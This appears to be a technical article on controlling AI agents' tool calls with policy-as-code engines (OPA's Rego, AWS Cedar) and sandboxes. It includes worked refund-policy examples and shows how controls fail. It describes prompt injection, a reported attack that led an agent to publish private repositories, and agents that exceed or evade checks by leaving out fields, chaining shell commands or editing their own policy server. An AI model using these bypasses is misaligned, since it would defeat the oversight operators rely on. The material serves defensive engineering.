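# Policy-as-code engines and network isolation as controls on AI agent actions

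## How agents act and where controls can be placed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file or sending a message, and receives their results. Two kinds of control limit what an agent can do. A policy engine checks each proposed action against written rules. In policy as code, those rules are kept as machine-readable text that a team can version, test and run like other software. A sandbox limits which files, processes and network destinations the agent's code can reach. Engineers developed both kinds of control for people and ordinary programs decades before language models could call tools, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

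### The agent loop

A language model only produces output, so a surrounding program has to carry out any action. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how the two interact for Claude models, and OpenAI's *Function calling* gives nearly the same steps. The program sends the model a user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model replies with ordinary text or with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The program runs the function and sends back the result with the conversation so far. The model may then make another call, and the loop continues until the model replies without a tool call.

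Suppose a customer tells an online shop's customer-service agent that a parcel never came. The model emits a call to look up the order, and the program runs the lookup, which returns an order worth $80. The model then emits a call to a refund tool with the order number and the amount, and the program passes the refund to the payment service. (OpenAI gives refunding a lost order as an example of a tool.) The model never contacts the payment service directly. Before the refund is sent, ordinary code holds the request as data, a function name and two arguments, and can refuse to run it.

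Not every action passes through that moment. A shell tool accepts any command as its argument, so one tool call can start a program that opens dozens of files and connections, none of which comes back to the loop as a separate call. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the developer's application usually receives notice of a call only after it has finished. Many organisations route tool calls through a separate service called a tool gateway. Gateways often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

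### Rules in the prompt

The easiest place to put a rule is the prompt, for example "never refund more than $100 without approval". The model will usually comply, but nothing forces it to, and it can break the rule because of an attacker or on its own.

Attackers can manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which is text in data that the agent reads and treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why this flaw is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, an attacker enters commands in a web form field meant for data. Programmers can prevent this completely with properly built queries, because a database engine can handle commands and data separately. A language model does not separate instructions from data. It predicts the next token from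 all the text before it, whether that text came from the developer or from a job applicant who hid "approve this CV" in white letters. Training a model to favour the developer's instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", since a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them. He advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools, and constraining the system's actions with deterministic safeguards outside the model.

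Models also break rules when nobody is attacking them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested agents on a simulated airline help desk whose policy existed only as a document. The booking tools would carry out any well-formed call, including cancellations that the policy forbade. In 78% of the failures with GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. Reddy and colleagues then added four gates, short deterministic functions that check a proposed call against the current database before a write goes through. The share of successful trials rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second run with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain.

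With the stronger GPT-5.2, the gates still fired in 43 of 250 trials. This figure is limited evidence of policy violations because nobody repeated the run, and a gate that behaves predictably can still encode the policy incorrectly. In the audit of the GPT-4o-mini runs, one gate was right every time it fired, while another was right 5% of the times it fired.

Microsoft engineers drew a similar lesson about prompts from a year of running an agent that maintains cloud systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Mehta and Agarwal (2026) add that a control inside the environment is hardly better than a prompt if the agent can inspect or change it, since it is "just one tool call away from being bypassed".

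### Borrowed credentials

The damage a bad tool call can do depends on the permissions it runs with. Ableidinger (2026) points out in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* that an agent running on someone's laptop typically inherits that person's access, often including the network, the file system and credentials in memory.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a GitHub example in which a user asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues of one repository. The task needs two read-only tools. But if the user has logged the agent in with a classic access token that has the broad "repo" scope, the agent can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can access. Attackers can exploit this extra access. In one reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to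 read its user's private repositories and publish their contents.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Organisations rarely achieve this for people. They grant access by role because, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), no one could set up each employee's permissions afresh for every task. A somewhat overbroad role does limited harm when the employee who holds it uses judgement and could be fired for misusing it, but an agent given the same role has the same access without those restraints.

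A narrower token would have stopped the GitHub attack, but it would also have blocked the user's next task, repairing a failed build, which needs write access. The usual compromise is to ask the user to approve each extra permission, but people tire of being asked. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Agents don't reliably limit their own privileges either. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a test over 544 scenarios in which six of eleven agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a less privileged one would have been enough.

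Authentication checks who is making a request, so an agent with a genuine token passes even when it attempts something the person did not delegate. Authorization is the separate decision about whether a particular action on a particular resource falls within what the person delegated. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should make that decision afresh at every tool call.

### Policy engines and enforcement points

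The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, divides authorization between two components. The policy engine evaluates a request against the rules and returns a decision. The enforcement point sends the request to the engine, then blocks or forwards the action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) shows the sequence for an agent. When the agent attempts an action, the enforcement point builds a description of the action's type, the tool's arguments and the context. The engine evaluates the rules against that description. If the decision is "allow", the enforcement point releases the call, and for a web request it can add the credential at this stage, on the server side. If the decision is "deny", the enforcement point blocks the call and the caller receives an explanation.

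How well this works depends on two old principles, for which Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is the usual reference. The first is default deny, which means that the system refuses whatever no rule permits. It makes mistakes in the rules easier to find. A missing permission is noticed quickly because someone cannot do their work and complains, whereas a missing prohibition lets the forbidden action succeed, and in normal use people may never notice.

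Complete mediation means that every relevant action passes through the enforcement point. This is harder to achieve for agents than for most software. *Kairos* (2026) notes that a monitor placed where the agent dispatches its tool calls covers only the actions that the agent declares. *AgentBouncer* (2026) instead checks at a lower level, by intercepting system calls, a running program's requests to the operating system to open a file or a connection, while a tool is executing. A fixed profile decides the common cases, and a language model decides the rest by assessing whether the request is necessary and safe. *AgentBouncer* then stores the model's decisions for the rest of the run, and can extend an approval to everything beneath a given resource. Saltzer and Schroeder warned designers to be sceptical of such remembered decisions, because authority may change after the check.

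The languages for writing these rules have a long history. Attribute-based access control grants access according to attributes of the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances, whereas older schemes relied on a list of names or roles. Its best-known standard is XACML, an XML-based language whose first version was adopted in February 2003 by OASIS, a standards consortium. When rules conflict, for example when one lets support staff issue refunds and another forbids refunds on suspect accounts, XACML uses a combining algorithm to decide the result. Under "deny-overrides" a single refusal prevails, and under "permit-overrides" a single permission does. A February 2026 draft, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026), makes the XML form one of several notations for a shared model, which OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL)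 Version 1.0* (2026) defines. Two newer languages, Rego and Cedar, matter more for agents. Rego is the language of the general-purpose engine Open Policy Agent (OPA) and descends from the logic language Datalog. Cedar, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, is deliberately restricted so that its policies can be analyzed mathematically.

### Network and process isolation

Isolation does not need a description of the action. Network isolation limits which network destinations a program can reach, and can block all of them. Process isolation limits which files, system calls and other processes it can access. A sandbox restricts a program using one or both. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines confinement, the hardest version of this task, as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data.

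The common mechanisms restrict different things:

- A container gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, the other processes and the network, and usually a cap on memory and processor time. It shares the operating system's kernel, the core that controls the hardware, with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel can offer a way out. Common container tools allow outbound connections unless someone turns them off.
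- A microVM is a small virtual machine with a kernel of its own. Code that takes over this kernel still has to break through the layer that simulates the hardware. By itself a microVM does not restrict the network either.
- A kernel filter restricts the system calls that a process may make, or the files it may open, and the kernel applies the filter at each attempt.
- An egress allowlist names the outside destinations that a sandboxed program may contact. A firewall or proxy, preferably outside the sandbox, refuses the rest.

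An allowlist can filter traffic by connection or by request. Connection-level rules cover only the host and port. A rule that allows connections to GitHub's API therefore allows an agent to publish a file as well as read an issue, because both actions use the same encrypted connection to the same address. Request-level rules cover the method, path or content of each request, so they can allow reading and block publishing. To apply them to encrypted traffic, a proxy usually has to decrypt it, so the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate and the proxy handles every secret in the traffic.

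Any of these controls can break, for example when a rule file fails to load, the engine crashes, or a lookup times out. A control that fails open then lets actions through, while one that fails closed refuses them. The gates of Reddy and colleagues fail open. If a gate raises an error, their test system records it and runs the call anyway, so that a bug in a gate cannot block legitimate work. That is reasonable in an experiment on task success but harder to defend when the gate protects a payment service. If controls fail closed, however, a fault in one shared engine can stop every service that queries it, and anyone able to crash the engine can stop those services on purpose.

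Default deny and failing closed are separate safeguards, and a system can have one without the other. In OASIS's model, a policy engine can return four results: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate. Default deny means refusing an action when the result is NotApplicable, which means the engine worked but no rule matched. Failing closed means refusing it when the result is Indeterminate because the evaluation itself went wrong, or when no answer arrives.

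### Six test actions

Because the controls work at different places, a common set of actions helps in comparing them. Suppose the shop's agent may refund up to $100, is working on one customer's complaint, and has a shell inside a sandbox with a short egress allowlist. An attacker's text or the model's own error leads it to attempt the following:

1. **A refund above the limit through a permitted tool.** The agent calls the refund tool, which it may use, with an amount of $5,000.
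2. **Reading a record outside the task.** The agent opens another customer's file, which its credential allows and the complaint does not require.
3. **Sending data to an unlisted host.** Code in the sandbox tries to upload customer records to a server that is not on the allowlist.
4. **Sending data to a listed host.** The same records go to a destination on the allowlist, such as a code-hosting service where the attacker also has an account.
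5. **A shell command that never passes the tool gateway.** The agent runs a program directly in its shell, and no call to the gateway describes what that program does.
6. **Misuse of a flaw in a permitted service.** The agent sends a service that it may contact, such as an internal store of software packages, a request that exploits a bug and makes the service do something its operators never intended.

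## A Rego policy in front of an agent's tools

Open Policy Agent (OPA) evaluates a set of rules against a JSON document and returns another JSON document. It has no built-in notion of a refund, a user or a language model. The AI SDK is a TypeScript library for building agents, published by the web-hosting company Vercel. Its *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* describes an add-on that sends every tool call to OPA before the tool runs. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of Python packages, offers a similar connection to OPA, covered in the tutorial *OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends*.

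### The path of one call

Suppose the shop's agent is about to refund $150, and the model has emitted a call to the refund tool. The AI SDK first runs an approval function, which acts as the enforcement point. The function builds this input for OPA:

```json
{
  "tool": { "name": "refund" },
  "args": { "order": "A-1042", "amount": 150 },
  "messages": [],
  "runtimeContext": { "role": "support" }
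}
```

The `messages` field, left empty here for brevity, holds the conversation and the run's earlier tool calls. The tool name and arguments come from the model, so an attacker who has planted text in a customer's email can influence them. The application supplies `runtimeContext`, and the policy has to read the user's role from there. If it read the role from the call's arguments, the model could set the role itself.

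OPA's decision leads to one of four outcomes. On "allow", the SDK runs the tool. On "deny", it returns a refusal to the model, with a reason if the policy includes one. On "requires-approval", the run pauses until a person answers. On "not-applicable", which means that no rule matched, the SDK runs the tool, so anyone who wants default deny has to write it into the policy. If OPA itself breaks, the SDK refuses the call.

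The gap matters most for tools that the policy's author didn't know about, because an agent that discovers its tools over MCP may find one that no rule covers. The SDK has a wrapper that sends unmatched tools to a human approver, or refuses them if the developer prefers. A separate filter can remove forbidden tools from the list before the model receives it. If that filter fails, the model gets no tools.

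Microsoft's toolkit uses a simpler exchange. The application passes a dictionary with fields such as `tool_name`, `agent_id` and `role`, and the toolkit uses it as the input when querying OPA for a single value, `allow`.

### A refund policy, line by line

The following policy lets an agent working for support staff refund up to $200, a slightly higher limit than the $100 assumed earlier.

```rego
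package shop.refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool.name == "refund"
    input.runtimeContext.role == "support"
    input.args.amount <= 200
}

decision := {"allow": allow}
```

The `package` line sets the path to the rules, so that the application can query `shop/refunds/decision`. The `default` line sets the value of `allow` when no rule produces one.

The block after `allow if` is a rule. OPA joins its three expressions with "and": the tool must be the refund tool, the role must be support, and the amount must be at most 200. If all three hold, `allow` is true. An author can add further rules with the same name, and OPA joins those with "or". A second `allow` rule can therefore only widen access. The last line wraps the answer in an object, one of the forms that the AI SDK accepts. Microsoft's toolkit would query `allow` directly. (The word `if` belongs to the current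 syntax. Both toolkits print examples in an older form without it.)

For a $150 refund, all three expressions are true and the tool runs. For a $450 refund, the last expression is false, so the rule produces nothing and `allow` takes its default value of false.

If a call has no amount, `input.args.amount` is undefined, which in Rego is neither false nor an error. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, an expression that refers to an undefined value is itself undefined, even when it uses `!=`. The rule produces nothing here either, so the default denies the call.

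### Allow unless denied

The policy above refuses every tool other than refunds, including the harmless order lookup, until someone writes a rule for it. It is tempting to list only what should be forbidden:

```rego
package shop.refunds

default allow := false

allow if not deny

deny if input.args.amount > 200
deny if input.runtimeContext.role != "support"

decision := {"allow": allow}
```

This version gives the same results as before for $150 and $450, and lookups work without further rules. But when the amount is missing, `input.args.amount > 200` is undefined, so `deny` is undefined too. In Rego, `not` succeeds when the expression after it is false or undefined, so `not deny` succeeds, `allow` becomes true, and the call passes. The `default` line has no effect because a rule has produced a value. If the refund tool treats a missing amount as "refund the whole order", an agent can exceed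 the $200 limit by omitting the amount.

A missing role gets through in the same way, since `!=` on an undefined value is undefined. Renaming a field does more lasting damage. If a developer changes `amount` to `total` in the tool, every call is still well formed and passes the tool's own argument check, but the deny rule never matches again. Moving the policy from the AI SDK to Microsoft's toolkit would cause the same problem, because `input.runtimeContext.role` becomes `input.role`. With default deny, the same change would stop all refunds, so users would quickly report it.

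| Amount in the call | Default deny | Allow unless denied |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | runs | runs |
| 450 | refused | refused |
| missing | refused | runs |
| 450, in a field renamed `total` | refused | runs |
| `null` | runs | runs |
| `"150"`, as text | refused | refused |

The last two rows follow from OPA's fixed order for comparing values of different types, a comparison that would raise an error in many languages. Null is below booleans, booleans are below numbers, and numbers are below strings, according to the reference for OPA's Go code on pkg.go.dev. Microsoft's *regorus 0.9.1*, an independent Rego interpreter, follows the same order. An amount of `null` is therefore "at most 200" and passes even the default-deny policy, while any text, including `"150"`, is above 200.

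A refund of minus $450 would also pass. Adding the line `input.args.amount > 0` to the `allow` rule fixes both problems, because only numbers fall between 0 and 200 in OPA's ordering of values.

Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* recommends `not` for catching missing fields. In its example, a request spells `email` as `e_mail`, and a rule denies any request for which `not input.email` holds. Adding `deny if not input.args.amount` fixes the refund policy the same way, though every field that a deny rule uses needs such a line. The example also, apparently by accident, gives the person's age as the text `"20"`, while another rule denies anyone whose `input.age < 18`. Rego sorts text above every number, so a twelve-year-old whose age arrived as `"12"` would also pass the age rule.

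### Other rules that silently do nothing

A typo in the policy has the same effect as a missing field in the request. The Open Policy Agent (OPA) documentation gives the example of a rule for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers, which should reject container images from outside one trusted registry. The rule mistakenly refers to `kind.kinds` instead of `kind.kind`. Given a request with two forbidden images, OPA returns an empty list of violations, as it would for a compliant request. If the policy author supplies a schema of the input, OPA reports the misspelled field before it evaluates anything. But OPA uses the schema only to check the policy, not to validate requests, so a call that omits the field still gets through.

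By default, OPA also ignores errors inside functions. If a deny rule converts the amount to a number and the model has written "450 USD", the conversion fails, the expression becomes undefined and the rule does not fire. OPA has a strict option that turns such failures into real errors, but it does not work for policies compiled to WebAssembly, a portable program format. Running policies compiled this way is one of the two ways the AI SDK can use OPA.

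Rules about lists also need care. Suppose a batch tool takes several refunds at once and a rule requires that `some` refund in the list is at most $200. A batch of $150 and $5,000 satisfies it. The rule should use `every` instead. But `every` is true for an empty list, so a rule that every approval on a list must be valid passes a request with no approvals.

Rego also lacks XACML's built-in algorithms for combining rules, so the policy author has to specify which rule prevails. An example in Microsoft's tutorial adds a `deny` rule for large requests from non-administrators. However, the toolkit queries OPA only for `allow`, and no `allow` rule in the example refers to `deny`, so the `deny` rule has no effect when OPA is the engine.

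Another example has the comment "Block file deletion unconditionally" above a rule that allows any tool whose name is not `file_delete`. OPA allows a call if any `allow` rule matches, so this rule permits every other tool, including code execution by an analyst. Administrators can still delete files, because a separate rule lets them use any tool.

The AI SDK's richer decisions can conflict. If one rule returns "allow" and another returns "requires-approval" for the same call, OPA reports an error because `decision` can have only one value, and the SDK refuses the call. This is safe but puzzling for a developer who expected a request for approval.

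### Testing a policy

A policy in its own file can have its own tests, which run without an agent or a model. As Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* explains, a test is an ordinary rule whose name begins with `test_`, and the words `with input as` substitute an invented request. This test covers the missing amount:

```rego
package shop.refunds_test

import data.shop.refunds

test_missing_amount_refused if {
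    not refunds.allow with input as {
        "tool": {"name": "refund"},
        "args": {"order": "A-1042"},
        "runtimeContext": {"role": "support"}
    }
}
```

`opa test` passes the default-deny policy and fails the allow-unless-denied one. Authors can replace stored data and functions in the same way, for example to test how a rule behaves on a Sunday.

Tests catch a missing amount only if someone thinks to include that case. OPA can report which lines of a policy the tests reached, but tests with $150, $450 and a wrong role exercise every rule in the allow-unless-denied policy and still miss its main flaw. Tests also reflect their author's assumptions about field names. After the change from `amount` to `total`, the old tests still pass because their invented requests contain `amount`. Replaying requests recorded from the live application would expose the mismatch. A smaller problem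 is that `opa test` succeeds when it finds no tests, unless the user adds `--fail-on-empty`.

The AI SDK offers a trial period called shadow mode, in which OPA evaluates every real call and the SDK logs the decision but runs the tool regardless. Its developers warn that a first version "almost always denies things you did not mean to" and advise inspecting the calls the policy would have stopped. Inspecting those calls reveals rules that are too strict, but the log shows a refund that a broken deny rule missed as an ordinary approval, so a team also needs to check a sample of the approved calls.

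### Getting rules to the engine and answers back

With the AI SDK, a developer can compile the policy to WebAssembly and run it inside the application, or run OPA as a separate server and query it over HTTP. The compiled policy avoids a network request for each decision, but the developer must rebuild and reload it after every change. A server can load new rules while the agents keep running, and several applications can share it.

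A running server usually fetches its rules and data together in a single archive called a bundle. The data might map employees to roles, so the policy does not have to change when someone changes jobs. In Open Policy Agent's example setup, the server requests updates from a bundle service by long polling, which means the service holds each request open until it has an update or a time limit passes. The operator can also configure a key for checking the bundle's signature. OPA keeps using the old bundle until a new one arrives, so a dismissed employee's role can remain valid for a while.

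Programs can also load rules directly. Open Policy Agent's *REST API Reference* lists an interface for managing policies alongside the one for evaluating them. In the AI SDK's example, OPA listens on the application's own machine, so an agent with a shell there could replace the refund limit with a single request unless the operator restricts the management interface. Mehta and Agarwal's warning about controls within the agent's reach applies here.

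Styra's *Preview API*, which documents a commercial edition of OPA, describes a response with no `result` field when OPA has no value for the address a program asked about. OPA does not return false in this case. The field can be missing because the address is misspelled, the bundle lacks the package, or the policy has no default.

Another cause is a request that doesn't put its data inside a field named `input`, as OPA expects. In *Warn when input attributes is missing in /v1/data body*, anderseknert (2022) reported that new users occasionally forget this field and get an empty response unless the policy has a default. In an allow-unless-denied policy, the mistake leaves every deny rule undefined, so OPA returns "true".

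A caller should therefore run the tool only if the result is exactly true. Code that checks whether the result is "not false" will run the tool on an empty response. If OPA cannot be reached or takes too long, the caller should refuse the call and record a fault rather than a policy denial, so that an outage is not mistaken for many forbidden refund attempts.

The AI SDK handles outages this way, but it also has a convenience function for development that approves every call when no policy is configured. If a production server uses this function and loses the setting that points to the policy file, the control is switched off without an error. The ordinary function would stop the application at startup.

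Microsoft's toolkit reports a failure in an `error` field next to `allowed`, and the caller should check both. When the toolkit runs rules locally on a machine without the `opa` program, it switches to its own small parser, which supports equality, inequality, negation and a few other patterns. Microsoft doesn't list comparisons such as `<=` among them, so the refund policy needs the real OPA.

The toolkit evaluates its own YAML rules first and consults OPA only if none of them matches. A single permissive YAML rule can therefore end the evaluation before OPA's limit is checked, even though the tutorial presents such a stack as defence in depth.

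### What the rules cannot check

The refund policy evaluates each call separately, so an agent can make three $150 refunds, $450 in total, and every call passes. The AI SDK's input includes the history of the run, so a rule could add up earlier refunds and reject the second one because it would bring the total to $300. But the total would reset to zero in the next conversation. A limit per customer needs a figure from the payment records, which the application can include in the input or the policy can look up during evaluation. AWS designed Strands Box around rules that depend on earlier actions.

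The purpose of a call is harder to check. An agent should read a customer's file only when handling that customer's complaint, but the call is identical either way. If the application adds the complaint's customer number to `runtimeContext`, a rule can require it to match the number in the call. No rule can determine whether the parcel really went missing, because the input has no field for that. The AI SDK's developers sensibly recommend using a policy where one can write an exact check on a field, and leaving judgements about free text to other tools.

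Shell commands combine both difficulties, because a single text argument can specify any action. If a policy forbids the agent's `git` tool from pushing code, an agent that also has a shell tool can still run `git push` there, because the rule applies only to the `git` tool. To prevent this, the AI SDK splits the shell command into a program and its arguments and applies the same rule to those.

Its sample code splits the text at spaces, which is not enough. `git status ; git push` begins with a program and an argument that the rule permits, but the shell then runs the push as well. The SDK's developers therefore advise refusing any command that the code cannot reduce to one clean invocation. A command such as `python report.py` can still pass this check, although its effects depend on a file that OPA never receives. For such side effects, the developers recommend running the tool in a sandbox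 and treating the sandbox as the real boundary.

### Carrying rules between organisations

So far, one organisation has controlled the agent, the policy and the tool. But an agent that shops for its user calls other organisations' services, which have no access to the user's OPA server. Programs usually get access to such services through OAuth 2.0, a standard in which an authorization server issues a token listing scopes, or fixed permissions. A broad scope such as "make purchases" cannot easily express a limit such as "one laptop, at most $900".

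*Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a Rego policy in the token. The agent sends the authorization server a policy and a plain list of the actions and addresses it wants to use. The server checks the policy's syntax, rejects dangerous functions such as outgoing web requests, compares the list with the agent's registered permissions, and asks the user for consent where necessary. It then issues a token containing the policy, which the shop evaluates on every request. If the policy lacks a condition the shop requires, such as a maximum amount, the shop can include a machine-readable description of that condition in its refusal, and the agent can apply for a new token.

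The draft requires the shop to refuse a request with status code 403 when the policy's result is false or undefined, and with 500 when the engine is unreachable or fails. But it only recommends a default of false. An `allow if not deny` policy returns "true" rather than an undefined result, so the rule about undefined results does not help with it. Field names are also a weak point, since the shop and the agent's developer have to agree on them separately for each service.

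The greater difficulty is that the agent proposes its own restrictions. Liu and colleagues warn that a malicious agent could submit a policy that looks strict but uses negation to allow something unintended. The authorization server is unlikely to detect this, because it does not have to analyse the Rego and may check only the plain list. It also cannot reliably confirm that a new policy is narrower than an old one, a problem the draft describes as undecidable in general. AWS restricted Cedar partly to make this kind of analysis possible. A shop that accepted these tokens would still need its own limits.

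The proposal is the first version (00) of an Internet-Draft, a working document of the body that standardises internet protocols. Authors from Alibaba Group, Cisco and Okta published it in June 2026, and it expires on 11 December 2026 unless they replace it. They intend it to become a standard, but a draft at this stage has no formal authority.

### The six test actions

Suppose the shop relies only on a default-deny Rego policy at its tool gateway, with the lower bound on refunds added and no sandbox rules. The six test actions then turn out as follows:

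1. A refund above the limit: stopped. The $5,000 is in a field that the rule checks. The agent could still pay out the same sum in many small refunds.
2. Reading a record outside the task: stopped only if the application tells OPA which customer the task concerns and a rule compares the numbers. A policy based on the role alone lets the call through.
3. Sending data to an unlisted host: missed. The upload starts in code that is already running, and no tool call describes it. OPA could check the address only if the agent used a web-request tool behind the gateway.
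4. Sending data to a listed host: missed for the same reason. If the agent published the records through a code-hosting tool behind the gateway, a rule could compare the destination account with the shop's own, which is more than a list of hosts can do.
5. A shell command that never passes the tool gateway: missed, because OPA receives no request and its rules never run.
6. Misuse of a flaw in a permitted service: missed when the request leaves directly from the shell. Through the gateway, the policy would probably allow it as well, since the call names a permitted tool and nobody can write a rule against a flaw that they do not know about.

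## Cedar policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS uses Cedar, its more restricted alternative to Rego, to control agents' tool calls on Bedrock AgentCore. AgentCore is its platform for building and hosting agents. AgentCore Gateway presents MCP servers, web APIs and small cloud functions to an agent as MCP tools at one address. Developers can attach a policy engine to the gateway, which then refuses every tool call that no Cedar policy permits. This feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

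### From a tool call to a Cedar request

AWS's *Policy Overview* traces a refund through the gateway. Along with the tool call, the agent sends a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is a signed set of statements, called claims, about the user. The gateway builds a request with four parts:

- The **principal** is the user. The identifier comes from the token, and the gateway attaches the other claims, such as a role, as tags.
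- The **action** is the tool that the agent wants to call.
- The **resource** is the gateway itself.
- The **context** holds the arguments of the call, under `context.input`.

In most Cedar applications, the resource is the item being protected, such as a document, and policies can read its attributes. AWS's *Schema constraints* specifies that in AgentCore the resource is always the gateway. A policy can therefore read the claims in the caller's token and the arguments of the tool call, but it can't look up an order's value or which customer a file belongs to.

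### Permit and forbid

A Cedar policy has an effect (`permit` or `forbid`), a scope that names the principal, action and resource, and optional conditions. This policy sets the shop's $200 refund limit:

```cedar
permit (
    principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<shop gateway>"
)
when {
    principal.hasTag("role") &&
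    principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
    context.input.amount > 0 &&
    context.input.amount <= 200
};
```

Everything after `when` must be true for the policy to apply. An `unless` clause can add exceptions.

To decide a request, the engine evaluates all the relevant policies. It allows the request if and only if at least one permit policy evaluates to true and no forbid policy does. If no policy of either kind evaluates to true, the engine refuses the request, which is known as default deny.

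The order in which Cedar evaluates policies doesn't affect the decision, because the decision depends only on whether any permit policy matches and whether any forbid policy matches, and no policy can change data or read another policy's result. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, one policy permits refunds under $500 and another forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. Cedar denies a $300 refund on a 100-day-old order whichever policy it evaluates first.

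Because a forbid always overrides a permit, a security team can set a limit that other teams cannot undo by adding permits. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen et al., 2024) gives the example of a to-do application in which any user may create a list, but a forbid stops interns. In Rego, the policy author has to connect `deny` to `allow`, which Microsoft's tutorial example did not do. The drawback of Cedar's rule is that exceptions have to go inside the forbid. To let managers refund old orders, the shop has to add an `unless` clause to the forbid, because a new permit alone has no effect. Managers still need a permit as well, since the clause only lifts the ban.

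Cedar has no general loops and no way to read files or contact other computers. Evaluation therefore always ends, usually in time proportional to the length of the policies, so a badly written policy can't hang the gateway. Leaving out loops also makes it possible to analyze policies, because a loop can run any number of times and in general no program can work out every result in advance.

Policy authors can easily undo Cedar's default deny by writing a broad permit. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS tutorial about an insurer, starts with a permit for every tool on the gateway. It then adds a forbid to stop policyholders from using one tool, which summarises claims. This works for the existing tools. But if a developer later adds a tool that deletes claims, every policyholder's agent can call it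 until someone writes another forbid.

### What the model can and cannot alter

One of AWS's examples permits a bulk discount for Platinum customers who order at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from the token, which the model can't change without invalidating its signature. But the model writes the arguments that specify the quantity and product types.

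AWS points out that the policy restricts these arguments to allowed values, whatever the model produces. But the policy can't check whether they are true. If the customer ordered 12 items and the model writes 50, the call passes. If the model leaves "limited_edition" out of the list of product types, the exception doesn't apply. Unless the discount tool checks the order in the shop's database, it would grant the discount. The 90-day rule has the same weakness because the order date is also an argument, so a model that writes yesterday's date gets past the forbid rule.

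Limits on a payment are more reliable because the argument determines what happens. If the model writes 150, the tool pays $150.

### Errors and missing fields

When a Cedar policy raises an error during evaluation, the engine skips that policy. This is safe for permit policies, because skipping one can't allow any additional requests, but skipping a forbid policy can let through a request that it should have blocked.

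In an example from One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), one policy permits all connections, and another forbids connections to an administrators' endpoint unless the field `viaAdminNetwork` is true. The application omits the field when a request comes from outside that network. Reading the missing field raises an error, so the engine skips the forbid policy and allows the connection. The undefined `deny` rule in Rego fails in much the same way. But Cedar's engine returns the error with its decision, so an application can refuse any request that produced one.

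Cedar's main protection is its validator, which checks policies against a schema before they take effect. It rejects policies that contain misspelled fields, compare incompatible types, or use an optional field without first checking that it exists. AgentCore generates the schema from the tools' descriptions and validates every policy against it. OPA's schema check is optional and does not catch missing fields.

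However, the validator can't tell whether the author handled a missing field correctly. Suppose the refund amount is optional and the shop combines a broad permit with this forbid:

```cedar
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<shop gateway>"
)
when { context.input has amount && context.input.amount > 200 };
```

The policy is valid because it tests for `amount` before reading it. But if the amount is missing, the condition is false, the forbid doesn't apply, and the broad permit lets the call through, as in the allow-unless-denied Rego policy. The forbid should apply when the amount is missing or above 200. If the same `has` test were in a permit, a call with no amount would be refused.

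Valid policies can also raise errors, for example when a sum is too large for Cedar's 64-bit integers. If a forbid policy adds the refund to a shipping fee and the model enters an extremely large fee, the addition fails and the engine skips the policy.

Cedar handles values of the wrong type better than Rego. Cutler and colleagues deliberately left out a null value, and comparing text with a number raises an error. An amount of `null` counted as less than 200 in Rego, but it could not satisfy the Cedar permit above.

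### What automated analysis finds

The validator checks names and types. A separate tool, Cedar Analysis, checks how policies behave across all possible requests. It translates the policies into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. To compare two sets of policies, the formula describes a request that one set allows and the other refuses. The solver either finds such a request, which gives the policy author a counterexample, or proves that none exists, which means the two sets are equivalent.

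Cutler and colleagues restricted Cedar so that this translation is exact. For standard questions, such as whether two policies are equivalent, the analysis finds every real difference and reports no false ones. In their tests on three sample applications, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

AWS illustrates the analysis with several faulty policies. One refund permit requires the customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", where the author meant "or". A customer has only one tier, so the permit can never apply. A discount permit applies if the quantity is at least 100, the quantity is below 100, or the customer is Platinum. Every quantity satisfies one of the first two conditions, so the permit always applies.

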